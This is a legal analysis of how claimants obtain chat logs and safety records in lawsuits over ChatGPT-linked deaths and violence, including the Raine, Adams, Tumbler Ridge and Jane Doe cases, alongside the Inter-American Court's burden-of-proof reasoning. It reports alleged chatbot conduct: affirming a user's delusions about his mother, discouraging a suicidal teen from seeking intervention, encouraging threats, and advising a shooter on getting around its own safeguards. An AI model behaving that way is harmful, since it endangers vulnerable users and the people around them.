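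A conversation log could serve as the blood test in a claim about a chatbot, since it records the hours of use and the answers the person read. The first step is harder because research on the effects of long conversations with chatbots is still new, whereas toxicologists had studied lead for decades before the residents went to court.

La Oroya also concerned a state's responsibility. The reasoning could help a family argue that its government had failed to supervise a dangerous product, but a civil court hearing a damages claim against the developer would normally still ask whether the product caused the death. A remedy can also fail after claimants win. In 2006, residents won a judgment from Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ordering health and environmental measures, but the state did not carry it out properly. The Inter-American Court found that this failure was a separate violation, unrelated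 to proof.

### Mexico's question about gun companies

Mexico asked the Court about private companies more directly in November 2022. It had sued American gun manufacturers in Massachusetts, and a federal judge had dismissed the suit that September under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields the industry from many claims over crimes committed with its products. Mexico asked whether careless or deliberate practices by gun companies can violate the rights to life and personal integrity, and what companies and states must do about them. It also asked how such immunities affect victims' right to go to court. The Court answered in Advisory Opinion OC-30/25.

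A remedy is harder to challenge as illusory when an evidence gap blocks the claim than when an immunity does, even if the claimant ends up with just as little. An immunity is set out in a statute that anyone can read, and it can end a case before the claimant has asked for any documents. A family that lacks the developer's records can file its claim, argue for years and lose for lack of proof, without being able to point to any one rule as the barrier.

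### Testing the climate analogy on AI

Most of the reasons paragraph 552 gives for flexibility apply to AI with little change. A judge cannot tell from reading a model's weights why it gave an answer, the claimant usually has less information than the developer, and the developer is often a large company.

The comparison is weaker when harm has many possible causes. In climate cases, many emitters contribute to one global problem, so a claimant struggles to single out a defendant. A family suing over a chatbot usually knows which company ran it, but has to deal with other possible causes within one person's life, such as an illness, a family conflict or an earlier suicide attempt. A presumption about how chatbots affect people in general could not settle how much each of these mattered.

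The causal presumption does not carry over to AI cases. An article on Verfassungsblog points out that it must be based on the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews published climate research. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied mainly on IPCC reports for the facts and noted that states widely recognise their rigour. A judge who applies the presumption therefore relies on a conclusion that thousands of scientists have checked and that neither party controls.

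Nobody has produced an equivalent for harm caused by AI. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the risks of advanced AI, and the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but neither provides a settled finding that a particular pattern of chatbot use causes suicide. More meetings of experts would not be enough to produce one, because researchers who study chatbot users depend on the developers' data, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere from anywhere.

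AI evidence falls well short of the Court's test for the best available science. Under that test, research should, among other things, follow peer-reviewed methods, state its uncertainties, and let others verify and reproduce it through published, non-confidential data and models. Even an honest report by a developer on its own safety tests may fail this standard if outsiders cannot repeat the work. Presuming causation from such material, or from the lack of it, would expose the developer to the unfairness that Hernández López feared.

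Environmental claimants also have the Escazú Agreement, a 2018 treaty on environmental information and justice in Latin America and the Caribbean. It requires its parties to have measures that make environmental damage easier to prove, such as the reversed and the dynamic burden of proof, "where appropriate and applicable". No comparable treaty in the region covers harm by AI, so a person harmed by AI would have to rely on the general rights in Articles 8 and 25.

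Those general rights are enough to support a narrower shift in the burden of proof. A judge could place the burden on the developer for facts about its own systems: which model version answered, whether a safety flag went off, and whether an employee saw it. In the Raines' case, OpenAI would have to show what happened after its system flagged Adam's messages, and would risk losing on that point if it could not. The family would still have to prove that the conversations were a substantial factor in his death. The U'wa decision suggests they would also have to explain what a missing record could have shown and why it mattered. The Rama and Kriol decision would help them most if OpenAI had the record and refused to produce it.

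Satellite evidence has no direct counterpart in AI cases, because outsiders cannot observe private conversations. But the duty to give claimants access to a suitable means of proof carries over, and for AI that usually means access to records inside the company. A developer might answer, as Hernández López did about satellites, that access must not become a forced transfer of technology. That objection would be strong if the claimant's expert wanted to take away a copy of the model, but much weaker if the expert wanted to run agreed tests on the developer's own machines under a protective order.

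Alongside its rules on evidence, the opinion sets out duties to create evidence before any dispute begins. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) reprints the paragraphs in which the Court told states to make companies disclose emissions along their value chains in an accessible form. States must enforce this through independent supervisors with enough staff, money and technical skill, and through investigations and penalties. For AI, the equivalent would be a duty to report serious incidents and keep the related records. These disclosure duties may be the most useful part of the opinion for people who do not yet know they have a claim.

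### How much weight an advisory opinion carries

An advisory opinion cannot lead to an enforceable order for compensation. Hunter and colleagues still consider the label "non-binding" misleading, because the opinion authoritatively states obligations that do bind states, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights is likely to hold a state to it in a later case. Many states also understand the duty of conventionality control to cover advisory opinions. The Court said that its climate standards apply to every state in the inter-American system, since they also derive from the American Declaration and the Charter of the Organization of American States. That would include the United States, which does not accept that the Declaration binds it.

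National judges have begun to use the opinion. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026) lists nine rulings up to September 2026 that cite the recent climate opinions, and most of them cite this one. In February 2026 Mexico's Supreme Court cited it as persuasive authority in a case about a neglected national park in Oaxaca, and emphasised reversal of the burden of proof in environmental cases. It then sent the case back for a lower court to examine whether the authorities had breached their duties. In June the constitutional chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court held that a shortage of official data did not excuse the state, so the government could not postpone climate assessments of individual projects for lack of local baseline data.

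The Costa Rican reasoning could be powerful against a developer that failed to keep records, but the defendant in that case was a government with a constitutional duty to protect the environment. All nine rulings concern the climate or the environment. In Chile, the Constitutional Court dismissed an environmental challenge on procedural grounds three weeks after the opinion came out, and only the dissenting judges relied on the *pro actione* principle. The opinion therefore does not guarantee that a court will relax its rules, even in environmental cases.

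The ruling most similar to a dispute with an AI developer came from Paris, outside the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. In June 2026, a court there ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to add missing emissions to its published risk plan within six months, and cited all three recent international climate opinions in support. But the court's power to make the order came from a 2017 French law that requires companies to publish such plans. A claimant seeking similar disclosure from an AI developer would also need a national rule that allows the court to order it.

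## The Adams case: a dead user's conversations with ChatGPT

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. Adams was 83 and, according to her estate, had never used it.

Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its business partner Microsoft, and 20 unnamed employees and investors in the San Francisco Superior Court on December 11, 2025. The suit was the first wrongful death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The known rulings on the two deaths concern only where and when the claims will proceed, and contain no finding that ChatGPT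 contributed to either death.

Even the date of the deaths is uncertain. The complaints give August 5, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* gives August 3 and adds that police found the bodies two days later, which may explain the difference. A full log would at least show when Soelberg last used ChatGPT.

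### What the estate had and what it lacked

Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats. According to Collins and colleagues, the videos show the chatbot telling him that he was not mentally ill, agreeing that people were conspiring against him and saying he had a divine purpose.

The bank relies on the chats that Adams's son posted. It alleges that when a printer in her home office blinked and disturbed him, ChatGPT told him that it was a surveillance device and that his mother knew about it. When he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, the chatbot allegedly treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

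Soelberg's published chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, but this proves little because he chose what to post. He may never have raised the subject, or he may have raised it in chats he kept private, perhaps in his last days. The bank cannot check because, it says, OpenAI has declined to provide the full history. OpenAI can check if it still has the chats.

The gap weakens the design defect claim least. A jury can watch the videos, see the chatbot agree with a delusion, and decide whether an ordinary user would expect that. But the bank also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg speak to a mental health professional. Extracts can't prove this, because a single such suggestion anywhere in the hundreds of hours of chats would disprove it.

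Causation is harder to prove for the bank than for the Raines, because Soelberg's crime came between ChatGPT's replies and Adams's death. Under California law, another person's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation, but a defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If Soelberg told ChatGPT that he wanted to hurt his mother, violence was much easier to foresee, and ChatGPT's reply would show whether it encouraged him or tried to stop him. Without a record of such an exchange, the bank has to argue that an attack on Adams was foreseeable because ChatGPT confirmed her paranoid son's belief that she was his enemy. A jury could accept that argument, but it is weaker than one based on an explicit threat.

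The claim that OpenAI failed to warn people and the bank's request for punitive damages both depend on what the company knew. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Any automatic flags on Soelberg's account would be relevant to both the claim and the damages, but the videos do not show them.

OpenAI's refusal does not prove that the conversations would hurt its case. They might contain repeated advice to see a doctor. Soelberg's history could also help the company. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, writes that his mental health began to decline in 2018, with a divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal acts. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

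### Who has a right to a dead user's chats

First County Bank represents the victim, who had no ChatGPT account. Emily Lyons administers Soelberg's estate and has sued OpenAI separately. In the Raine case, one family represents both the victim and the user. Matthew and Maria Raine sue partly as their son's successors in interest, meaning they take over the claims he would have had if he had lived.

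An heir's simplest argument is ownership. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users keep their rights in what they type and own the model's answers, as far as the law allows. If the chats were Soelberg's property, they passed to his estate when he died. This helps Lyons more than the bank, which would need her cooperation or a court order. Even for Lyons the argument is incomplete, because owning a text does not necessarily oblige the company that stores it to supply a copy. In the statement that Collins and colleagues quote, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but gave no reason for refusing.

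Most American states, including Connecticut and California, have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which lets an executor obtain a dead person's digital property. Its drafters were thinking of email and online accounts. Under the act, a company can withhold the contents of electronic communications unless the user consented or a court orders disclosure, but it must disclose other digital property unless the user objected or a court decides otherwise.

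A conversation with a chatbot could fall under either rule, because it looks like an exchange of messages but only one participant is a person. If a judge treated the chats as communications, Lyons would need a court order or evidence that Soelberg had agreed to disclosure. His videos show that he was willing to publish some of his chats, but not that he consented to the release of the rest.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, also restricts what communications providers may disclose without a user's consent. In a 2017 dispute over a dead man's Yahoo emails, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of his estate could consent to disclosure on his behalf.

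Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2018. The parents of a 15-year-old girl who had died in a Berlin underground station wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether she had meant to kill herself. The court held that her contract with Facebook, including access to her account, had passed to her heirs, much as diaries and letters do. Facebook had objected that the girl's friends had written to her in confidence. A chatbot developer could not easily make that objection, because the user is the only person writing in the conversation.

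Privacy is still a serious reason not to give heirs automatic access. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families. Adam Raine, for example, told ChatGPT that nobody else knew of his suicide attempts. A living user might want a guarantee that relatives will never read such messages. But in American law, a claim for invasion of privacy generally ends when the person dies, and a judge can still issue a protective order.

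Once a lawsuit has begun, ownership of the conversations matters much less, because either estate can request them in discovery on the ground that they are relevant. If OpenAI refuses, the estate needs a judge who can order the company to hand them over.

### Two estates in two courts

The order that paused the Raines' case on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also covered the Adams case, although the bank had opposed coordination. Judge Murphy removed OpenAI's own pending request for a pause from the calendar as moot. Less than eight weeks after suing, the bank could ask OpenAI for the missing conversations but, at least for a time, could not ask the court to compel OpenAI to produce them.

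Lyons had filed her suit in the federal court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025. She claims that ChatGPT caused both deaths and, like the bank, sues for product defect, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. On March 10, 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case or pause it during the state case. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026), the company argued that her suit would waste court resources and split the litigation. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court case, under which a federal court may give way to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records the estate's reply that the two suits were distinct.

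Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on April 13. Under this doctrine, a federal court should not pause a case if there is "substantial doubt" that the state case will resolve it, and he found such doubt here. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The claims over missing warnings could also be decided differently, because OpenAI might have known about one danger and not the other. Seeborg added that duplicate proceedings are common and that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law.

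Hagens Berman accurately lists the ruling as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but the motion concerned which court should go first, and Seeborg did not rule on what ChatGPT had done.

The ruling may matter more for evidence than for liability. If Seeborg had paused the federal case, Lyons too would have had to wait for the state proceedings. Instead, the user's estate can seek the conversations in federal court, which the state pause does not cover. The conversations matter to both the bank and Lyons, but Seeborg's distinction affects which other records each needs. The bank would look for evidence that OpenAI knew of users who became violent, and Lyons for evidence that it knew of users who harmed themselves. Even if OpenAI gives Lyons the conversations, a protective order might prevent her from sharing them with the bank.

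It is unclear whether OpenAI has since produced the conversations. In November 2026, Hagens Berman's case page described the federal suit as active and now before Judge William Orrick, and its timeline mentioned no disclosure. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has not produced them, since parties often exchange documents in discovery without announcing it.

### What the Raines can plead with a transcript

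Because the Raines have their son's conversations, they can count what is in them. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, and that his daily use grew from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 (48%) scored above 50% confidence for self-harm.

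Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may include mentions of suicide hotlines, so some could be the same referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence. The Raines also allege a tenfold increase in messages with self-harm language over the same months in which their son's daily chats rose steeply. Much of that increase could reflect heavier use if "tenfold" refers to the number of such messages, but if it refers to their share of all his messages, the conversations themselves had become darker. Anyone with the dated transcript can settle this by calculating that share for each month. The bank cannot do this for Soelberg, because his videos do not show how many messages he sent in total.

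Single exchanges may prove more than totals. According to the Raines, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. This is direct evidence on specific causation because it records both his wish for someone to intervene and an answer that discouraged him from seeking that intervention. Without the transcript, his parents could still have alleged that ChatGPT was badly designed and that he used it heavily, but they could not have known about this exchange.

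OpenAI relies on the same conversations to argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), it pointed out that Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI can also cite lines quoted in the Raines' own complaint as evidence that his distress had other causes. In them, Adam says that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and that his mother said nothing when he tried to make her notice an injury. The Raines include the exchange about his mother because ChatGPT replied that it saw him even if she did not.

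A transcript doesn't show whether what a user typed was true. This is obvious in Soelberg's case, but it also applies to Adam's account of how other people treated him. To test such statements, a court needs medical records and testimony from relatives and friends. Here the family has the evidence, so OpenAI has to ask for it.

OpenAI also argued, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, because its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, who represents both the Raines and First County Bank, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The conversations cannot establish whether OpenAI foresaw such use. The evidence for that would be in its research and internal discussions. On those matters the Raines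 are little better off than the bank. They allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after it changed ChatGPT's instructions in May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they believe but cannot yet prove.

Courts usually accept such allegations when only the defendant knows the facts, so missing records don't necessarily end a case at the start. But before discovery, a federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The bank can probably meet that standard because Soelberg published some of his chats. A family with neither a transcript nor videos of the chats might know only that a relative who died had a ChatGPT account.

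OpenAI's positions in the two cases are hard to reconcile. About two weeks after OpenAI complained that the Raines' extracts lacked context, the bank alleged that the company would not give it the full history, leaving it with only extracts. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed nothing new to the Raines, who already had their son's chats, and that it need not give the bank the full history until a court orders it to. Even so, if extracts can mislead a court about Adam Raine, the same risk applies to Soelberg.

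### Settling before the evidence comes out

A lawsuit can also end before anyone outside the company sees the records, usually after a judge lets the claims proceed and the company faces demands for internal documents and sworn questioning of its executives. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot popular with teenagers, reached that stage in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The judge allowed most of the family's claims and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

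In a confidential settlement, the company pays, the family withdraws its claim, and both agree not to discuss the terms. No court rules on causation. If the company has already handed over documents, a protective order usually requires the family's lawyers to return or destroy them, so the next family has to start again.

A settlement may still be the best outcome for grieving relatives. It is faster and more certain than a trial and keeps painful conversations private. Under the Inter-American standard, a settlement can provide redress without establishing whether a violation occurred, but a claimant who freely accepts one has given up that finding rather than been denied it.

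The choice to settle is less free when only the company has read the conversations. A developer that knows they are damaging to its case has a reason to settle early, while one that knows they are harmless can offer little or wait for trial. First County Bank would have to judge any offer without knowing whether the conversations were damaging. A claimant in that position might accept much less than the claim is worth, or refuse a fair offer and lose.

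Coordination offers some protection, because lawyers for all the families can work from the same documents, and if one family settles, the others still need them. OpenAI reported after the February order that the claimants' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases. A settlement with every claimant at once could still keep the documents private. Florida law limits this kind of secrecy by making an agreement unenforceable where it conceals a public hazard, which can include a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. California, where both estates have sued, has no equally broad rule.

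## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: conversations of someone who harmed others

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant, injured about two dozen others and killed herself.

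The victims took no part in her conversations with ChatGPT, so neither they nor their families had a copy. First County Bank at least had the videos that Soelberg posted, whereas the Tumbler Ridge families had to start from what journalists uncovered.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automatic review system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for scenarios involving gun violence. The magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported that employees debated whether to notify the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as The Canadian Press (2026) reported on February 20. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later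 apologised to the town for not having alerted the police to the banned account.

The first known suit was Canadian. Patriquin (2026), in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, reports that Cia Edmonds, whose daughter Maya Gebala survived being shot in the head and neck, sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March. In April, the families of seven victims, including Maya's, sued OpenAI and Altman. On September 2, pupils, teachers and others who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in the federal court in San Francisco. The province is suing too, so a government can also lack evidence that a developer holds.

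Courts in British Columbia also make parties disclose relevant documents, so the families did not have to sue in California just to get discovery. But a judge in San Francisco has more direct power over OpenAI, and Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering.

### What each account could prove

The families accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The first account matters most to the failure-to-warn claim, because OpenAI had reviewed it, and the second to the claim that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar.

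The failure to warn is hard to fit into existing law. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Later Californian rulings largely limited the duty to victims the therapist could identify, and it is unsettled whether a developer has a similar duty. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), which summarises a later Mother Jones article, OpenAI closed one account over scenarios set in a well-known shopping mall. If that is right, OpenAI can argue that it had no sign that the school was a target. The families can reply that the police needed the user's name more than they needed to know the target.

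The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a call to police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. That depends on what Canadian police knew about Van Rootselaar and what they could lawfully have done. Canadian authorities hold that evidence, so OpenAI's files cannot settle the question.

To prove aiding and abetting under California law, a claimant must show that the defendant actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. The conversations in the second account may show help, but they cannot show that anyone at OpenAI knew, and the company says nobody did. To test that statement, the families need to know whether the second account set off any flags and how OpenAI checks whether a banned user has returned. When Mother Jones published *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* in April 2026, it was still unclear why the company had found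 the account so late, and OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's questions about it.

### What the claimants' lawyers have obtained

The claimants' lawyers have the conversations and probably received them by early November, about nine months after the shooting. By December 3, requests to seal the logs had been pending for more than a month, and the claimants had proposed their own redactions, which they could hardly have done without reading the logs. OpenAI most likely handed the logs over in discovery, although it could have done so under a private confidentiality agreement.

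On this point, the lawsuits seem to have given the claimants what they lacked. The police had not provided it. An RCMP spokesman told The Canadian Press that every company asked for information had complied, but investigators do not normally share such material with people bringing civil claims while an investigation is open. Even Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had not known of the specific conversations until the magazine published them, according to his office.

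No public report shows that OpenAI has also handed over the safety records behind the ban and the decision not to call the police. The September complaints suggest that the claimants did not have them then. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) describes one complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. It also alleges that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, "or someone in his chain of command" overruled them, and that Altman ratified the decision. The claimants plead this "on information and belief", the same phrase the Raines used for facts they could not yet prove. Lawyers who had the internal messages would not need to leave open who overruled the investigators.

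OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns played no part. In the statement that Bond quotes, he does not deny that the investigators recommended a call. The remaining factual dispute is narrow, and a few emails or case file entries could probably settle it. Full transcripts from both of Van Rootselaar's accounts would not help, because she never saw what OpenAI's employees wrote about her.

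### Judge Corley's ruling on secrecy

Documents that parties exchange in discovery are not normally public. This changes when a party files them in court, because Americans have a general right to read court records. In the federal courts of the western United States, a party that wants to seal a record closely connected to the merits of a case must give compelling reasons, backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in disclosure. A lower standard, "good cause", applies to records attached to minor procedural motions.

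OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court to keep the logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she applied the stricter standard and found that OpenAI and Altman had not met it. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already made many of the conversations public.

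OpenAI gave three more specific grounds:

- It cited the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 privacy law. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.
- It pointed to British Columbia's privacy law on how online platforms use personal information. She dismissed this as a "vague reference", and noted that no person or body from the province had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending.
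- It raised the continuing police investigation. But the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it.

The second and third grounds failed largely because OpenAI was speaking for others who had not asked it to. That reasoning is sound for the police, who can easily write to a judge, but less convincing for privacy. Van Rootselaar and her mother were both dead, and a classmate she mentioned in a chat might not know the chat existed.

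Corley's point about media coverage also has an uncomfortable implication. Mother Jones relied on unnamed sources for its two articles, in September and November, about the conversations. If earlier publication weakens the case for sealing, whoever leaks part of a record makes the rest easier to unseal. The families did not need the leak as proof, though. A court requires evidence that a document is genuine, and a log that OpenAI produces is much easier to authenticate than magazine excerpts.

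At the claimants' request, the judge allowed narrow redactions of tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. She refused their request to redact some sexual content. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", and the public could not follow that issue without its answers.

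Accounts of what should happen next differ. The Canadian Press reports that Corley ordered the documents to be released on December 8, except for the weapons material, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for sealing that material. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a slower process. The claimants would file amended complaints on December 8 quoting the chats at length, while the two sides argued over redactions to the complete logs. The article appeared on December 7, when the release was still due to go ahead, and mentions no stay.

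If the second account is right, the public will first see the excerpts that the claimants' lawyers chose to quote. OpenAI objected to this kind of selection in the Raine case. Its best response here would be to support releasing the rest.

### If the Stored Communications Act did apply

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act when people were beginning to leave private messages on companies' computers. The Act covers services offered to the public that let users send and receive electronic communications, or that store or process data for customers. It prohibits them from disclosing the contents of what they hold. Exceptions include cases where the user consents, police have a warrant, or American authorities need the information in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

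ChatGPT does not fit easily into either group. It does not carry a message to another person, and if OpenAI counts as the recipient of what a user types, the Act lets it consent to disclosure. ChatGPT looks more like a service that processes data, but the Act protects such data only if the provider has no authority to access it for other purposes. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) notes that chatbots such as ChatGPT keep prompts and answers to improve quality and safety, which goes beyond processing a request. The Act might be more likely to protect data from a business account whose contract forbids such uses.

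Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and another judge could reach a different conclusion on a fuller argument.

A different conclusion would mean that a claimant could not make the provider hand over the contents of someone else's conversations, however relevant, because courts have generally found no exception in the Act for civil subpoenas. Claimants usually get round this by asking the user, whom a judge can order to produce the messages or consent to their release. After Tumbler Ridge, the claimants would have had to find someone with authority over the estate of the person who shot their children. A woman whose former partner used a chatbot to harass her would have to obtain the chats from him.

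Most of the case law concerns companies that receive a subpoena in other people's disputes. OpenAI is the defendant here, so it would be relying on a user's privacy to protect itself from suit. The Act also lets a provider disclose messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property. OpenAI might argue that it could use a conversation that helped its defence, while the claimants could not demand one that hurt it. A judge would probably find a way to prevent that, but the claimants would first have to know that the damaging conversation existed.

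Some evidence would remain available. The Act allows providers to give private parties account records that do not reveal contents, such as the dates someone used the service. Emails between OpenAI's employees would also be available because they are not a user's communications, although the company might have to black out passages that quote the chats. The families could perhaps prove that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as one of the April complaints puts it, without being able to show a jury what Van Rootselaar had written. That might be just enough for the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, but it would leave almost no evidence for the claim that ChatGPT helped her.

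### A stalking victim's emergency order

In a California case from April 2026, a claimant won access to another person's chats much faster. The woman, suing as Jane Doe, says that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to send her death threats. Police arrested him in January, but a court found him unfit to stand trial. She feared that he would return to ChatGPT once he left a mental health facility.

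Doe sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on April 9. The next day, her lawyers asked for urgent measures in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing on May 6, and to give Doe's legal team copies of his chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued.

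First County Bank had sued in the same court four months earlier, through the same law firm, and in February the court paused the case before the bank had the full conversations. The difference was probably urgency, since Doe was alive and in danger and the logs might show what the man was planning. A family suing over a death cannot make that argument, although it may need the evidence just as much. Kahn's order shows that a court can tell a developer to find and copy one user's conversations within days, so the effort involved is a poor reason for months of delay.

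Doe's case also depends on a safety record. She alleges that OpenAI's automatic system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, she alleges, an employee reviewed the account and decided the suspension was a mistake. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse. Her copy of the notice could help prove that OpenAI received it, but only the company's records can show what the reviewer read before restoring the account. Kahn ordered OpenAI to produce the chat logs, and Bloomberg Government mentions no other records in the order.

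### The privacy of a user who is not in court

Neither Van Rootselaar nor Doe's former boyfriend is a party to these lawsuits, so neither has a lawyer there to object. If people expect lawyers to read their conversations with a chatbot, some who are thinking about violence or suicide may stop describing their thoughts to it. That could prevent harm if the chatbot would have encouraged them to act on those thoughts, but it could also mean that some are never told to see a doctor.

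In the publishers' litigation against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein gave less weight to users' privacy because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (quoted by the law firm Jones Walker). This is a fair reason for treating a chat differently from a wiretapped phone call, but a weaker reason for publishing the chat, since a person who confides in a company has not agreed to let strangers read it.

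The victims' need for proof justifies giving their lawyers access to the conversations. In both cases, the request covered only the conversations of one user who had harmed, or allegedly harmed, specific people. With a protective order in place and unrelated chats removed, the remaining loss of privacy seems small compared with the loss of a claim for lack of evidence.

Public access needs a different justification, because the claimants can prove their case from sealed documents. It helps people outside the lawsuit, since anyone can read a public court file, including legislators and the next family with a similar claim. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code after she read the September article. A court record would be a firmer basis for new law than a magazine's anonymous sources.

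However, publication cannot be undone, and some readers may look for something to imitate. The weapons redactions address the most obvious danger but may not cover everything. The Canadian Press, citing the magazine, reports that ChatGPT also advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. Corley's decision is easiest to defend for the passages the claims depend on, and harder to defend for anything in the logs about people who had no part in the shooting.

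A living user normally deserves notice and a chance to object before a developer hands over their conversations. In Doe's case, a man she feared could have learned from that notice that she was about to read his plans. A judge can address this risk by examining the logs privately first, or by ordering the developer to give them to the claimant's lawyers immediately and hearing the user's objections before anyone else sees the logs.

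## News publishers against OpenAI: 20 million logs and the training data

News publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI are the clearest evidence that an American court can force a developer to open its systems to inspection. On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news publishers followed, including the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. A federal court in Manhattan now handles their cases together with a proposed class action by authors.

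The publishers need OpenAI's training data to show which articles the company copied, and its conversation logs to show how often ChatGPT repeats them to users. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Whether it applies depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

### Searching the training data on OpenAI's machines

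The Times first asked for documents about its articles in the training data in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves in a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied.

Much of what the public knows about that room comes from a heavily redacted motion in which the publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing discovery (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say their lawyers and experts had to fly across the country to use the room and faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also allege that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started.

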